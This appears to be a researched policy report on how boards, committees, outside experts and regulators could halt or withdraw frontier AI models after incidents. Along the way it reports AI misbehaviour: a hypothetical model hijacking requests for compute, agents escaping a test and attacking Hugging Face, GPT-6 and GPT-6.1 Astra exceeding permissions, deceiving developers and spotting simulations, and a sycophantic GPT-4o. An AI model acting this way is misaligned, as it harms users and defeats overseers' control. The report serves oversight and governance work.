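# Advisory bodies with emergency powers in AI incident response

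## What is an emergency advisory body, and what could it decide after an AI incident?

An emergency advisory body is a standing group, mostly from outside a company, that the company or another party can convene when something goes badly wrong. A charter sets out in advance who belongs to the group, what powers it has, and when and for how long it can use them. Drug trials already use such bodies. In AI, the emergency would involve a model that the public already uses, and the idea exists mainly as a proposal, often a brief one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) suggests in one sentence that a company in an emergency might call on pre-vetted experts, from government or independent organisations, to help patch a model or advise on the response. It doesn't specify who would choose the experts or whether the company would have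 to follow their advice.

### The decision

A company that learns a model with millions of users may be dangerous can have only hours to decide whether to leave it running, though the evidence may stay patchy for days. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes an imaginary case. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of requests to a newly released model return irrelevant answers. An hour later the figure is 30%. An automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential customers, and by five o'clock the security team has concluded that there was a hack. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader consults the company's playbook and shuts the model down without further permission. The team later finds that the model itself was the hacker, and had been hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power.

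Shutting down was the right decision in that story, but a mistaken shutdown can do serious harm. It can break the products that other firms have built on the model, which in some industries could lead to deaths, and customers may move to a competitor. Waiting can be worse, because nobody can take back a stolen model or a pathogen recipe that a user has read, and automated systems fail quickly. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software glitch. Developers have milder options, known as deployment corrections, such as cutting off some users or functions, but someone still has to choose among them.

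TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told a parliamentary committee how they would treat a warning from Britain's intelligence services or its AI Security Institute. OpenAI's representative said the company could halt the deployment or training of a model it controlled. Anthropic's said it would withdraw a model if the evidence was convincing. Both added that they do not always control copies that other firms host. Even for models they control, the companies themselves decide what evidence is convincing.

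*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) divides the problem of stopping an AI system into four questions: what people can technically interrupt, who has the authority to do it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. An emergency advisory body is an attempt to answer the last three, since a better off-switch helps only with the first.

### Basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators need a more precise definition, so California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets a threshold of more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now in Congress, uses the same figure.

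A deployment incident is an event in which a model already in use causes serious harm, or in which someone finds that it threatens to. California's SB 53 defines a similar term, "critical safety incident", in four parts, three of which require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An advisory body whose charter used this definition as its trigger would mostly meet after harm had occurred. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to what an emergency body would need, because it counts the theft of a model or the loss of control over one as an incident even if nobody is hurt.

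Normal procedure means the reviews, approvals and meetings an organisation ordinarily uses to make a decision. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a lab with an executive safety officer, internal advisory and review committees, and board oversight. Staff report worrying behaviour through an internal chat platform, and the lab can fall back on a weaker, trusted model or on human workers if it loses confidence in its main system. These arrangements give the lab a real capacity to respond, but Perez compared the leading developers' published safety frameworks and found none that provides for halting a model already running.

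Invocation means declaring an emergency, which brings emergency powers into force. A pre-agreed power is one that the parties wrote down before any incident, together with its conditions and limits. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, which concerns state governors rather than companies, argues that the trigger, scope and duration of emergency powers should be settled before anyone has a reason to stretch them. Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days, unless the legislature extends them, but only in 2021, after the governor had used emergency powers in the pandemic.

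### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that discussions of AI incidents often treat as one. The Forum is an industry group whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

In information sharing, developers, researchers and governments continually exchange what they know about threats and weaknesses before any incident has happened. They stop if they fear being penalised for candour. In incident reporting, a developer formally notifies a public authority about a specific event, usually because the law requires it. Incident response is the work of containing the harm and recovering from it in real time, usually under pressure.

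An emergency advisory body is part of incident response, but it could not simply wait for developers' reports, because they may arrive too late. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A panel of experts convened by California's governor wants to cut the 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). By the time it reports, the developer will already have made its first decisions, and probably the important ones. The Forum warns against assuming that a duty to report creates any capacity to respond.

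The Forum expects the developer's own technical, legal and security teams to lead a response. It lists the outsiders who may join them: legal counsel, forensic and technical consultants, cybersecurity contractors and, in serious cases, government agencies or sector-specific bodies. The lawyers and consultants are there to help the developer, and the agencies become involved through the reporting rules. No outsider on the list has the agreed job of telling the developer whether to keep the model available.

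### A ladder of powers

An emergency advisory body's charter determines what it could decide after an AI incident. These powers range from weak to strong. Most of the examples below come from governments, inspectors or company committees, because AI has so few emergency bodies.

1. To hear of the incident. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed that independent experts in universities and civil society receive developers' risk assessments and their accounts of accidents and near misses.
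2. To advise. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group that recommends safeguards for its models. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, according to the passages of its framework in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).
3. To receive a public reply. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, want developers to answer outside evaluators in a published report that says which recommendations they will adopt, and how.
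4. To trigger a review. The FRONTIER Act would create independent verification organisations, licensed outside bodies that assess a developer's safety measures. One that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, as a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) explains. The Secretary would then consider an emergency order.
5. To delay. OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 model in mid-2026 at the US government's request. Perez notes that the delay rested on voluntary agreements, so the government asked for it without having a power to impose it. In an incident, a body with this power could hold up an update or a wider rollout.
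6. To order a temporary restriction. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* summarises a bill that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, while final ones would generally last up to 90 and be renewable.
7. To approve the model's return. O'Brien and colleagues include a "moratorium" among their options, under which a model stays down until an independent review clears it.

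The important difference is between the power to trigger a review, which may embarrass a company but leaves it in charge of its model, and the power to delay, which can hold the company to a course it does not want. The power to approve a model's return also deserves more attention than it gets, because a developer that has agreed to it cannot end the emergency alone, and every day of waiting costs it money. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when operation may resume.

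A charter could also combine these powers in an unusual way. For example, it might let a body restrict a model for two days but give it no say in what happens after that.

### What the word "advisory" leaves open

A body's name does not show where it stands on the ladder. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises, and the leadership decides. The safety monitoring boards of drug trials also consist of advisers, but O'Brien and colleagues describe a stronger arrangement in the COVID-19 vaccine trials, where a trial paused if either the board or the company found an adverse event concerning. The board then investigated and recommended whether to restart, and regulators reviewed its recommendation. The board could therefore stop a trial by raising a concern, but it could only advise on restarting. Placing an AI body on the ladder requires reading its charter to find out what happens if the company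 disagrees with it.

It also matters whether the body works during an incident or after it. In July and August 2026, two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's AI agents had escaped a test and broken into the systems of another firm, Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion. An investigator can wait for the logs and correct a first account that turns out to be wrong, as happened in this case. A body that guides the response has to give advice while the logs are still coming in, and some of that advice will look mistaken later.

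Vetting models before release is different from giving advice in an emergency. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body with a majority of independent technical experts on its board. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that developers would at first submit models to it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. A month is a reasonable time to examine a product that has no users yet, but doing that well would not show how the same experts would perform if they had to respond to an incident overnight.

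An emergency advisory body is hardest to distinguish from a board of directors. Charnock and colleagues give the board as an example of an "independent oversight body" and suggest sending serious concerns to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A board committee may well be independent of the chief executive, but it is still part of the company, and directors have to consider the company's fortunes as well as the public's safety. An outside body is meant to be free of concern for the company's fortunes.

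### The case for outsiders, and the main doubt

The case for an outside body rests mostly on this freedom from commercial pressure. O'Brien and colleagues expect developers to set too high a threshold for restricting their own models, because they bear the costs immediately and may lose customers to a less careful rival. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but few other products depended on either. Developers would find it much harder to withdraw a model that hospitals and banks have built into their systems. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects on principle to leaving such decisions to a handful of executives, since the public's safety then depends on who happens to be in charge. She is equally critical of review bodies that the companies help to design.

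There is some evidence that missing authority is a practical problem. Perez had two language models code 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms, and in roughly 80% of them nobody stopped the system. Among the incidents where a stop was possible but did not happen, those involving harms such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring were mostly ones where people had some means of intervening but no clear authority to use it. For physical harms and AI agents, people mostly lacked the technical means. An outside body could help where authority is missing, but it could do little where the technical means are missing, and agents are behind some of the most alarming incidents of 2026. The database also covers all kinds of AI harm, so the figures are limited evidence about emergencies at frontier developers.

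Outsiders are not necessarily independent either. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs because they want to be asked back, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

The main doubt is whether an advisory body could make competent decisions under time pressure. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else does, a gap that Kolt and colleagues call an information deficit, and most people able to judge a frontier model already work for the companies that build them. When METR and Redwood investigated an incident at OpenAI, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was so large that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A panel called in at short notice would know less than these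 skilled investigators, who had six days on site.

Part of this problem can be fixed. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators can analyse an incident faster if they have agreed their access in advance and already know the developer's systems. The same should hold for an emergency body, provided that its members keep their knowledge current during long periods without incidents. Speed is harder to arrange. In the hypothetical case of the hijacked requests, the security team could not wait for the chief executive, so it would probably not have waited for an outside committee either. An outside body might be more useful a few hours later, when the model is offline and the company has to decide whether to keep it offline.

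## How do organisations leave normal procedure in an emergency?

Organisations that often face emergencies settle the hard questions in advance, including who takes charge, what that person may do without asking permission, and when the emergency arrangement ends. Emergency services in the United States share a method called the Incident Command System, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) teaches. For attacks on computer systems, a standard reference is the guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), last revised in April 2025. Neither covers AI models that go wrong, but a frontier developer would have to answer the same questions.

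### Declaring an incident

Emergency procedure begins when somebody declares an emergency. Security teams see a huge number of events every day, such as logins and software updates, and most are harmless. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current guidance, advises organisations to define in advance what counts as an incident and to declare one when events meet the definition. The team applies its criteria to what it knows about the activity and what it has to assume, while allowing for known causes of false alarms.

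The next step is to decide how serious the incident is. FEMA's *Incident Complexity Guide* uses a scale from Type 5, the simplest, to Type 1, the most complex. Nelson and colleagues warn against handling incidents in the order they arrive, and suggest ranking them by factors such as the importance of the affected system, how far an attacker has got and how hard recovery will be. A serious incident may need more staff, which they call escalation, or more senior managers, which they call elevation.

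A charter could use the same device and have an outside body convene only above a certain level of severity. The weak point would be the first estimate of severity, because if the company's own rating decided whether outsiders were called, an underestimate would keep them out. Nelson and colleagues describe judging an incident's magnitude as one of the most challenging parts of the work, and a team that checks only the systems it already knows about may let the incident continue elsewhere.

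### Putting one person in charge

Under the Incident Command System, the first responder to arrive takes command and assesses what has happened, who is in danger, what area to isolate and what help to send for. Someone else may take over later. NIST's guidance is looser and only suggests that organisations consider naming a lead for each incident.

An incident commander needs authority to act. A fire chief probably already has it for a burning building, because it comes with the job. For an incident that is more complex or outside the commander's jurisdiction, FEMA's *Lesson 3 Overview* calls for a delegation of authority from an elected official, the head of an agency or, in a company, the chief executive. The delegation can be spoken, but FEMA prefers it in writing and supplies a sample letter. The letter gives the commander full authority to manage the incident within the agency's policy.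 It names the person the commander answers to and a stand-in if that person is unavailable, and specifies when the authority takes effect. FEMA also wants a delegation to set out legal and financial limits, reporting requirements, and the conditions the commander must meet before handing over or leaving.

In the imaginary case of the model that hijacked users' requests, the company's playbook served the same purpose as this letter, because it gave the security team's leader permission in advance.

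Decisions then follow a single chain of command. The commander sets objectives and chooses strategies, and an operations section, if there is one, works out the tactics. In FEMA's example, a lorry has crashed near a river. The objective is to stop hazardous material reaching the water by six in the evening, the strategy is to use barriers, and the tactic is to build a dam of absorbent material below the crash. A developer could likewise set an objective, such as ending all access to a misused function by three in the morning, and leave its engineers to decide how. FEMA puts saving lives first, stabilising the incident second and preserving property third, which would place a developer's lost revenue last.

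### Handover, stand-down and review

When NIST published the 2012 edition of its guidance, most organisations finished dealing with an incident in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, according to Nelson and colleagues, so one person cannot stay in charge throughout. Under FEMA's rule, a commander keeps the delegated authority until the incident ends, a relief commander takes over, or the commander is removed for good reason. Whoever takes over needs an accurate record of what the team has done and why. Under the NIST guidance, the team can keep records by any method from a paper logbook to automatic recording, provided it protects them from tampering and restricts who can read them, since they may describe weaknesses that attackers could still use.

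Emergency measures also need an end. Nelson and colleagues recommend considering how long a measure will last when choosing it. Their examples are a workaround that the team must remove within hours, one that it must remove within two weeks, and a permanent fix. Rescission is the formal ending of an emergency measure once stated conditions are met. In the NIST guidance, the team declares recovery over when the incident meets set criteria, then writes an after-action report on the incident, the response and the lessons. If recovery lasts for months, the team should pass on urgent lessons before it ends.

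### What changes and what does not

When an organisation leaves normal procedure, one person can take steps that would otherwise go through several departments, although senior leaders often keep the biggest decisions for themselves. Nelson and colleagues give shutting down a critical service as an example of such a decision, and a frontier developer may have to make it at night.

The standard of evidence also changes, because the team has to act on incomplete information. It may want to wait and learn more. Security teams sometimes leave an intruder active inside an isolated environment to watch what the intruder does, and a developer might have similar reasons to keep a misbehaving model running. Nelson and colleagues say the team should consult its lawyers before leaving an intruder active, because the intruder could use the delay to break into other systems.

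Organisations get consent for emergency measures in advance, because nobody will have time to ask for it during the incident. Managers agree to the commander's powers when they approve the policy, and customers and suppliers agree to interruptions when they sign their contracts.

An organisation's legal duties still apply in an emergency. It has to notify regulators, customers and anyone else the law specifies, and Nelson and colleagues want designated people to do it. FEMA states explicitly that an official who delegates authority keeps ultimate responsibility for the incident. By the same logic, a chief executive who followed an outside body's advice could not shift the blame to that body.

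Both systems already give outsiders a role. Nelson and colleagues suggest that an organisation could authorise its internet or cloud provider to contain certain attacks automatically, such as a flood of traffic meant to knock a website offline. The contract should specify what the provider may do, including whether it can switch services off. All fifty US states belong to a compact for helping each other in disasters, and FEMA advises that agreements of this kind cover payment, the recognition of professional licences and the procedure for requesting assistance. An emergency advisory body would need similar agreements before an incident, covering its access to systems and its duty of confidentiality. Its position would be harder than an internet provider's, because a provider that blocks an attack is doing what its customer wants, whereas the advisory body may have to tell a developer to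 withdraw a profitable product.

### Deployment corrections

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues applied this approach to frontier AI in a four-stage framework for deployment corrections, which they modelled on NIST's 2012 guide.

The first stage is preparation. The developer works out how its model might contribute to a catastrophe and sets thresholds for acting. One suggested threshold is evidence that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer would then call an emergency meeting and decide to restrict the model to safety-critical customers and move everyone else to an older one. The developer also writes a response plan, trains staff to use it, and agrees fallbacks with customers who cannot do without the service, such as an earlier model, conventional software or a human operator.

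During monitoring, staff test the released model, watch how people use it and collect reports from users, researchers and journalists. They have to separate real incidents from false alarms, and too many false alarms may lead them to stop treating alerts as emergencies. In the next stage, execution, the developer alerts the relevant authorities and other companies, contains the damage and starts to repair the cause. Closing one account may be enough to contain the damage, but not if the user has already circulated the pathogen design. Repair is slower because the developer may have to change the model and then check that the change has not created new faults.

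In recovery, the last stage, the developer decides whether to restore the model. O'Brien and colleagues would set an extremely high bar for restoring a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, and would ideally have outside auditors and testers take part in the checks.

The corrections range from mild to drastic. A developer can block particular users, admit only those on an approved list, or cap the number of prompts per hour. It can filter the model's outputs, limit how much text it can take into account, or restrict its freedom to act without instructions. It can also forbid high-stakes uses or cut the model off from tools such as a web browser. The final option is shutdown, which can mean taking the model off the market, cutting the power to the machines that run it, or destroying it. By 2023, OpenAI had already blocked users in Italy and had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written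 text because it was inaccurate.

Two of the paper's invented cases show how a developer might choose its response. In the first, a company raises the limit on prompts per hour, and people start running its model as an autonomous agent. Journalists discover that political groups are using these agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except a few safety-critical customers, then lifts it several months later. In the second, attackers use a rival's leaked model to write prompts that defeat a company's filters, and the company's model begins to give out dangerous information, including a process for developing airborne rabies. The company considers keeping the model available to approved customers, but withdraws it completely because the attackers could hack those customers' accounts.

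Full shutdown is the most expensive correction. Besides breaking products and losing customers, a developer that has promised a minimum level of service may be liable for the interruption, and may feel pressure to bring back a dangerous model too early. O'Brien and colleagues recommend writing exceptions for emergencies into these contracts. They also suggest that companies could share the losses through a mutual insurance fund like those that shipowners use. Even an affordable shutdown may achieve little if competitors' models have the same flaw, or if anyone can download the model and run it independently. O'Brien and colleagues regard most of these restrictions as unenforceable for openly released models.

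O'Brien and colleagues describe some ways a company could divide the authority to order a correction, without recommending one. Software could act automatically where people would be too slow, for example by blocking a pathogen design before the user sees it. A company could also share the power to stop. Any worker on Toyota's production line can pull an "Andon cord" to trigger a pause, and Amazon lets customer service agents take a defective product off sale. An outside body could also have the power to trigger a pause. The developer could make its plan binding through public commitments or penalties, or a government could require a plan by law. The paper also puts outside experts on the response team, though their role is to supply knowledge the company lacks.

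### What OpenAI has written down

OpenAI's published documents describe in fairly full detail who approves a model, but give much less detail about who withdraws it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Models above the "High" capability threshold need adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

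OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group oversees this system. When OpenAI updated the framework, it explained that the group's recommendations to the leadership range from approving a release to asking for more tests or stronger protections. A board committee has oversight.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023 made the Safety Advisory Group responsible for "maintaining a fast-track process for handling emergency scenarios" and also provided for safety drills. OpenAI replaced that version in April 2025, so the wording is not good evidence of how the company would act today. The fast track could have brought a recommendation to the company's leadership sooner, but it would not have given anyone outside the company a part in the decision.

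In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said that its platform safety teams monitor the usage and behaviour of released models, take enforcement action when necessary, and report what they learn to the teams that work on safety earlier in development. These tasks resemble the monitoring and execution stages of O'Brien and colleagues' framework. OpenAI's description does not cover how large a restriction the platform safety teams can impose on their own authority.

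The newest document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), explains for regulators how the company's practices meet its legal obligations under California's SB 53 and the EU's rules. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

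### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. This was serious because 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 2 May OpenAI published a longer and unusually frank account of its decisions before and during the withdrawal.

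The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that people sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and that the changes together probably weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

The update did well in OpenAI's usual tests before release. The company also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and the small number of users who received the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no test for it. The company relied on the favourable numbers rather than the testers' impressions. The A/B test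 was poor evidence about sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of user approval that had helped to cause the problem.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched the early signs for two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

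OpenAI's account uses "we" for both the launch and the withdrawal, without naming the person or committee that made either decision. The company called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to treat behaviour problems, such as sycophancy and deception, as grounds for blocking a release even when the metrics look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, let some users try certain updates early, and announce even small changes. These promises mainly concern releases, and OpenAI did not set a threshold for the next withdrawal or say who would order it.

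An outsider could have made the most difference before the launch, when the testers' unease conflicted with the measurements. Someone with no stake in shipping the update might have asked for another week. But OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so an outside body would have had no reason to ask about it. The body would have needed a standing right to be told of testers' objections, which a company that releases updates often might find burdensome.

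Users could see the model's behaviour for themselves over the weekend, and an outside body could also have gathered their complaints and asked for a review on Saturday. Nelson and colleagues recommend that organisations give third parties a way to report possible incidents and take the reports seriously. A Saturday review would at best have brought the withdrawal forward by a day or so. On Sunday night outsiders could have added little, since OpenAI's engineers had a quick remedy and a previous version to return to.

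Outsiders could have been useful again once OpenAI had restored the old version. OpenAI investigated its own mistake, and nobody else had checked its early assessment of the causes. An independent reviewer could have examined the training changes, or asked to see the new sycophancy tests before the next update went out. This could all happen at a fairly relaxed pace because users could see the fault and the previous version was safe to restore. If the older version had shared the fault, OpenAI would have had to choose between leaving a harmful model in use and taking it away from everyone who relied on it.

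## What authority do boards, trusts and outside experts hold over frontier developers?

When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update in April 2025, it already had a committee that could delay a release. OpenAI has since put that committee's powers in writing for two state attorneys general. Anthropic has a trust that appoints directors, and both companies have promised outside evaluators much closer access to their work. None of these bodies has clear power to make a company withdraw a model already in public use.

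### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. In September, after a 90-day review of the company's safety practices, it became an independent oversight body on its own recommendation. The Decoder listed four members then: Zico Kolter, the committee's chair and head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had left the committee, so it no longer included anyone from management. But all its members were OpenAI directors, so it is part of the board rather than an outside panel.

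In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, had reviewed the plan and agreed not to object in return for commitments. The commitments appear in a memorandum signed by the California Attorney General (2025) and in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

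Under the commitments, the committee belongs to the nonprofit. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*.

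The nonprofit's board was barely separate from the company's at first. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed the restructuring, pointed out in September 2026 that every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Two directors who joined both boards that summer run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers. The attorneys general had required the nonprofit to have a second director who served only on its board by late October.

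Paul Christiano, whose appointment the OpenAI Foundation announced in September, seems to meet this requirement, since he attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. Christiano, who also joined the committee, led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on model testing for the US government. Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that, a day after joining, Christiano said publicly that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The committee therefore has at least one member willing to criticise the company in public.

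### Does the committee's power reach models already in use?

The committee can require OpenAI to take measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Neither of the published commitments mentions withdrawing a model after release, so they do not settle whether the committee could require that.

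A generous reading of the provision would cover withdrawing a released model, since the committee oversees both development and deployment, and taking a dangerous model offline is an obvious way to reduce a risk. Not For Private Gain reads the provision this way and describes it as a power to stop deployment. A lawyer for the company could reply that "up to and including" sets an upper limit, and that the most drastic measure listed is blocking a model's release. Withdrawing a model that hospitals already depend on is a more drastic step.

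The approval right has a similar gap. It applies when the company proposes to do something, but leaving a faulty model online needs no new action, so the committee may have nothing to refuse. On this reading, the committee could probably block the company from restoring a model it had already taken down, because that would be a new action, but could not order the company to take one down. This would be an odd but useful combination of powers.

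The contract behind the approval right might resolve the question. California's attorney general is entitled to a copy, but Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the contract's terms and had never publicly explained what counts as a safety and security matter. Until OpenAI does, the only power the committee clearly holds is the power to delay.

### What the committee has done

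Kolter declined to say in November 2025 whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings are confidential. He gave more detail in May 2026, when he testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. Kolter said the company had not pushed back.

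This is good evidence that the committee can delay releases. It's much weaker evidence about what the committee could do in an emergency, because Kolter was describing unreleased models, for which the committee could take the time to ask for more data. He did not say why the releases were delayed or for how long.

In an emergency, somebody would first have to tell the committee. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 describes an incident response plan that starts when a concern comes from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then judge how serious the incident is and notify the "appropriate internal teams", and response teams investigate and contain it. OpenAI does not mention the committee in this part of the document, though it promises to show the committee any material changes to the framework. The chair would also learn of an incident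 if someone told the company's directors.

Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew of earlier failures to contain OpenAI's agents before they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack.

The committee's resources are also a problem. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any staff are assigned to help them, although the company must provide the nonprofit with the people and resources it reasonably needs. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. A part-time committee without staff can review a report that the company has prepared over several weeks, but it would find it much harder to check the company's account of an incident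 overnight.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but didn't reliably stay within the tasks and permissions it had been given, and didn't communicate well enough with users about what it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had also been more deceptive in internal tests, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*.

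Jain gave reasons for the decision but did not say who made it, and The Business Times does not mention the committee. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI apparently made it without any outside authority.

Managers may have dropped Astra on the advice of the internal Safety Advisory Group before the committee had to consider it, or the committee may have asked questions that the company could not answer in time for an October release. Kolter's testimony shows that the committee has delayed models this way before, and there would be little public evidence of such a delay. The published evidence fits both possibilities, so the shelving of Astra cannot count as a known use of the committee's power.

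Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and the news broke a day before OpenAI's developer conference. OpenAI's willingness to accept this suggests it took the test results seriously. A competitor under the same pressure might have released the model anyway. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether companies may release them.

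OpenAI also faced a harder question that week, which was whether to restrict a model already on sale. On the day it confirmed that it was shelving GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, the version then available. Jackson reports that in simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It also invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret, but the institute still found them concerning. Restricting GPT-6 would have disrupted people already using it, whereas shelving GPT-6.1 took nothing away from anyone. An emergency advisory body would exist mainly for decisions about models already in use.

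### The attorneys general

Unlike the committee, the attorneys general are outside OpenAI. Their agreements with the company give them regular information but no role in the first hours of an incident. In California, the company's senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, or more often if needed, and some of the nonprofit's directors must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain major changes, such as a change in who controls the company, and the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review them. This process is sensible for a merger but wasn't designed for an emergency involving a model, and a notice that arrives at the weekend counts as filed on the next business day.

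The attorneys general have other legal powers. On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, the California attorney general who had accepted OpenAI's commitments, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports Bonta's claim that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had tested dangerous models without proper oversight.

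The lawsuit also names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bonta's claims are based on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. He is seeking court orders and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. OpenAI has called the suit unfair, and no court has ruled on it. The state acted four months after the attack.

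### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's advisers

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust acts through the directors it appoints, so its influence over a running model is indirect. If the trustees disagreed with the company during an incident, they would have to persuade those directors, who would then have to persuade the rest of the board. That could take days, so in the first hours of an emergency the trust could do little more than advise. It can probably do more good beforehand, by choosing directors who would be prepared to withdraw a profitable model.

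The OpenAI Foundation has a similar power, since it appoints and can remove the company's directors. Replacing a board is a drastic response to a faulty model, and OpenAI's leadership crisis of 2023 suggests that it is also slow.

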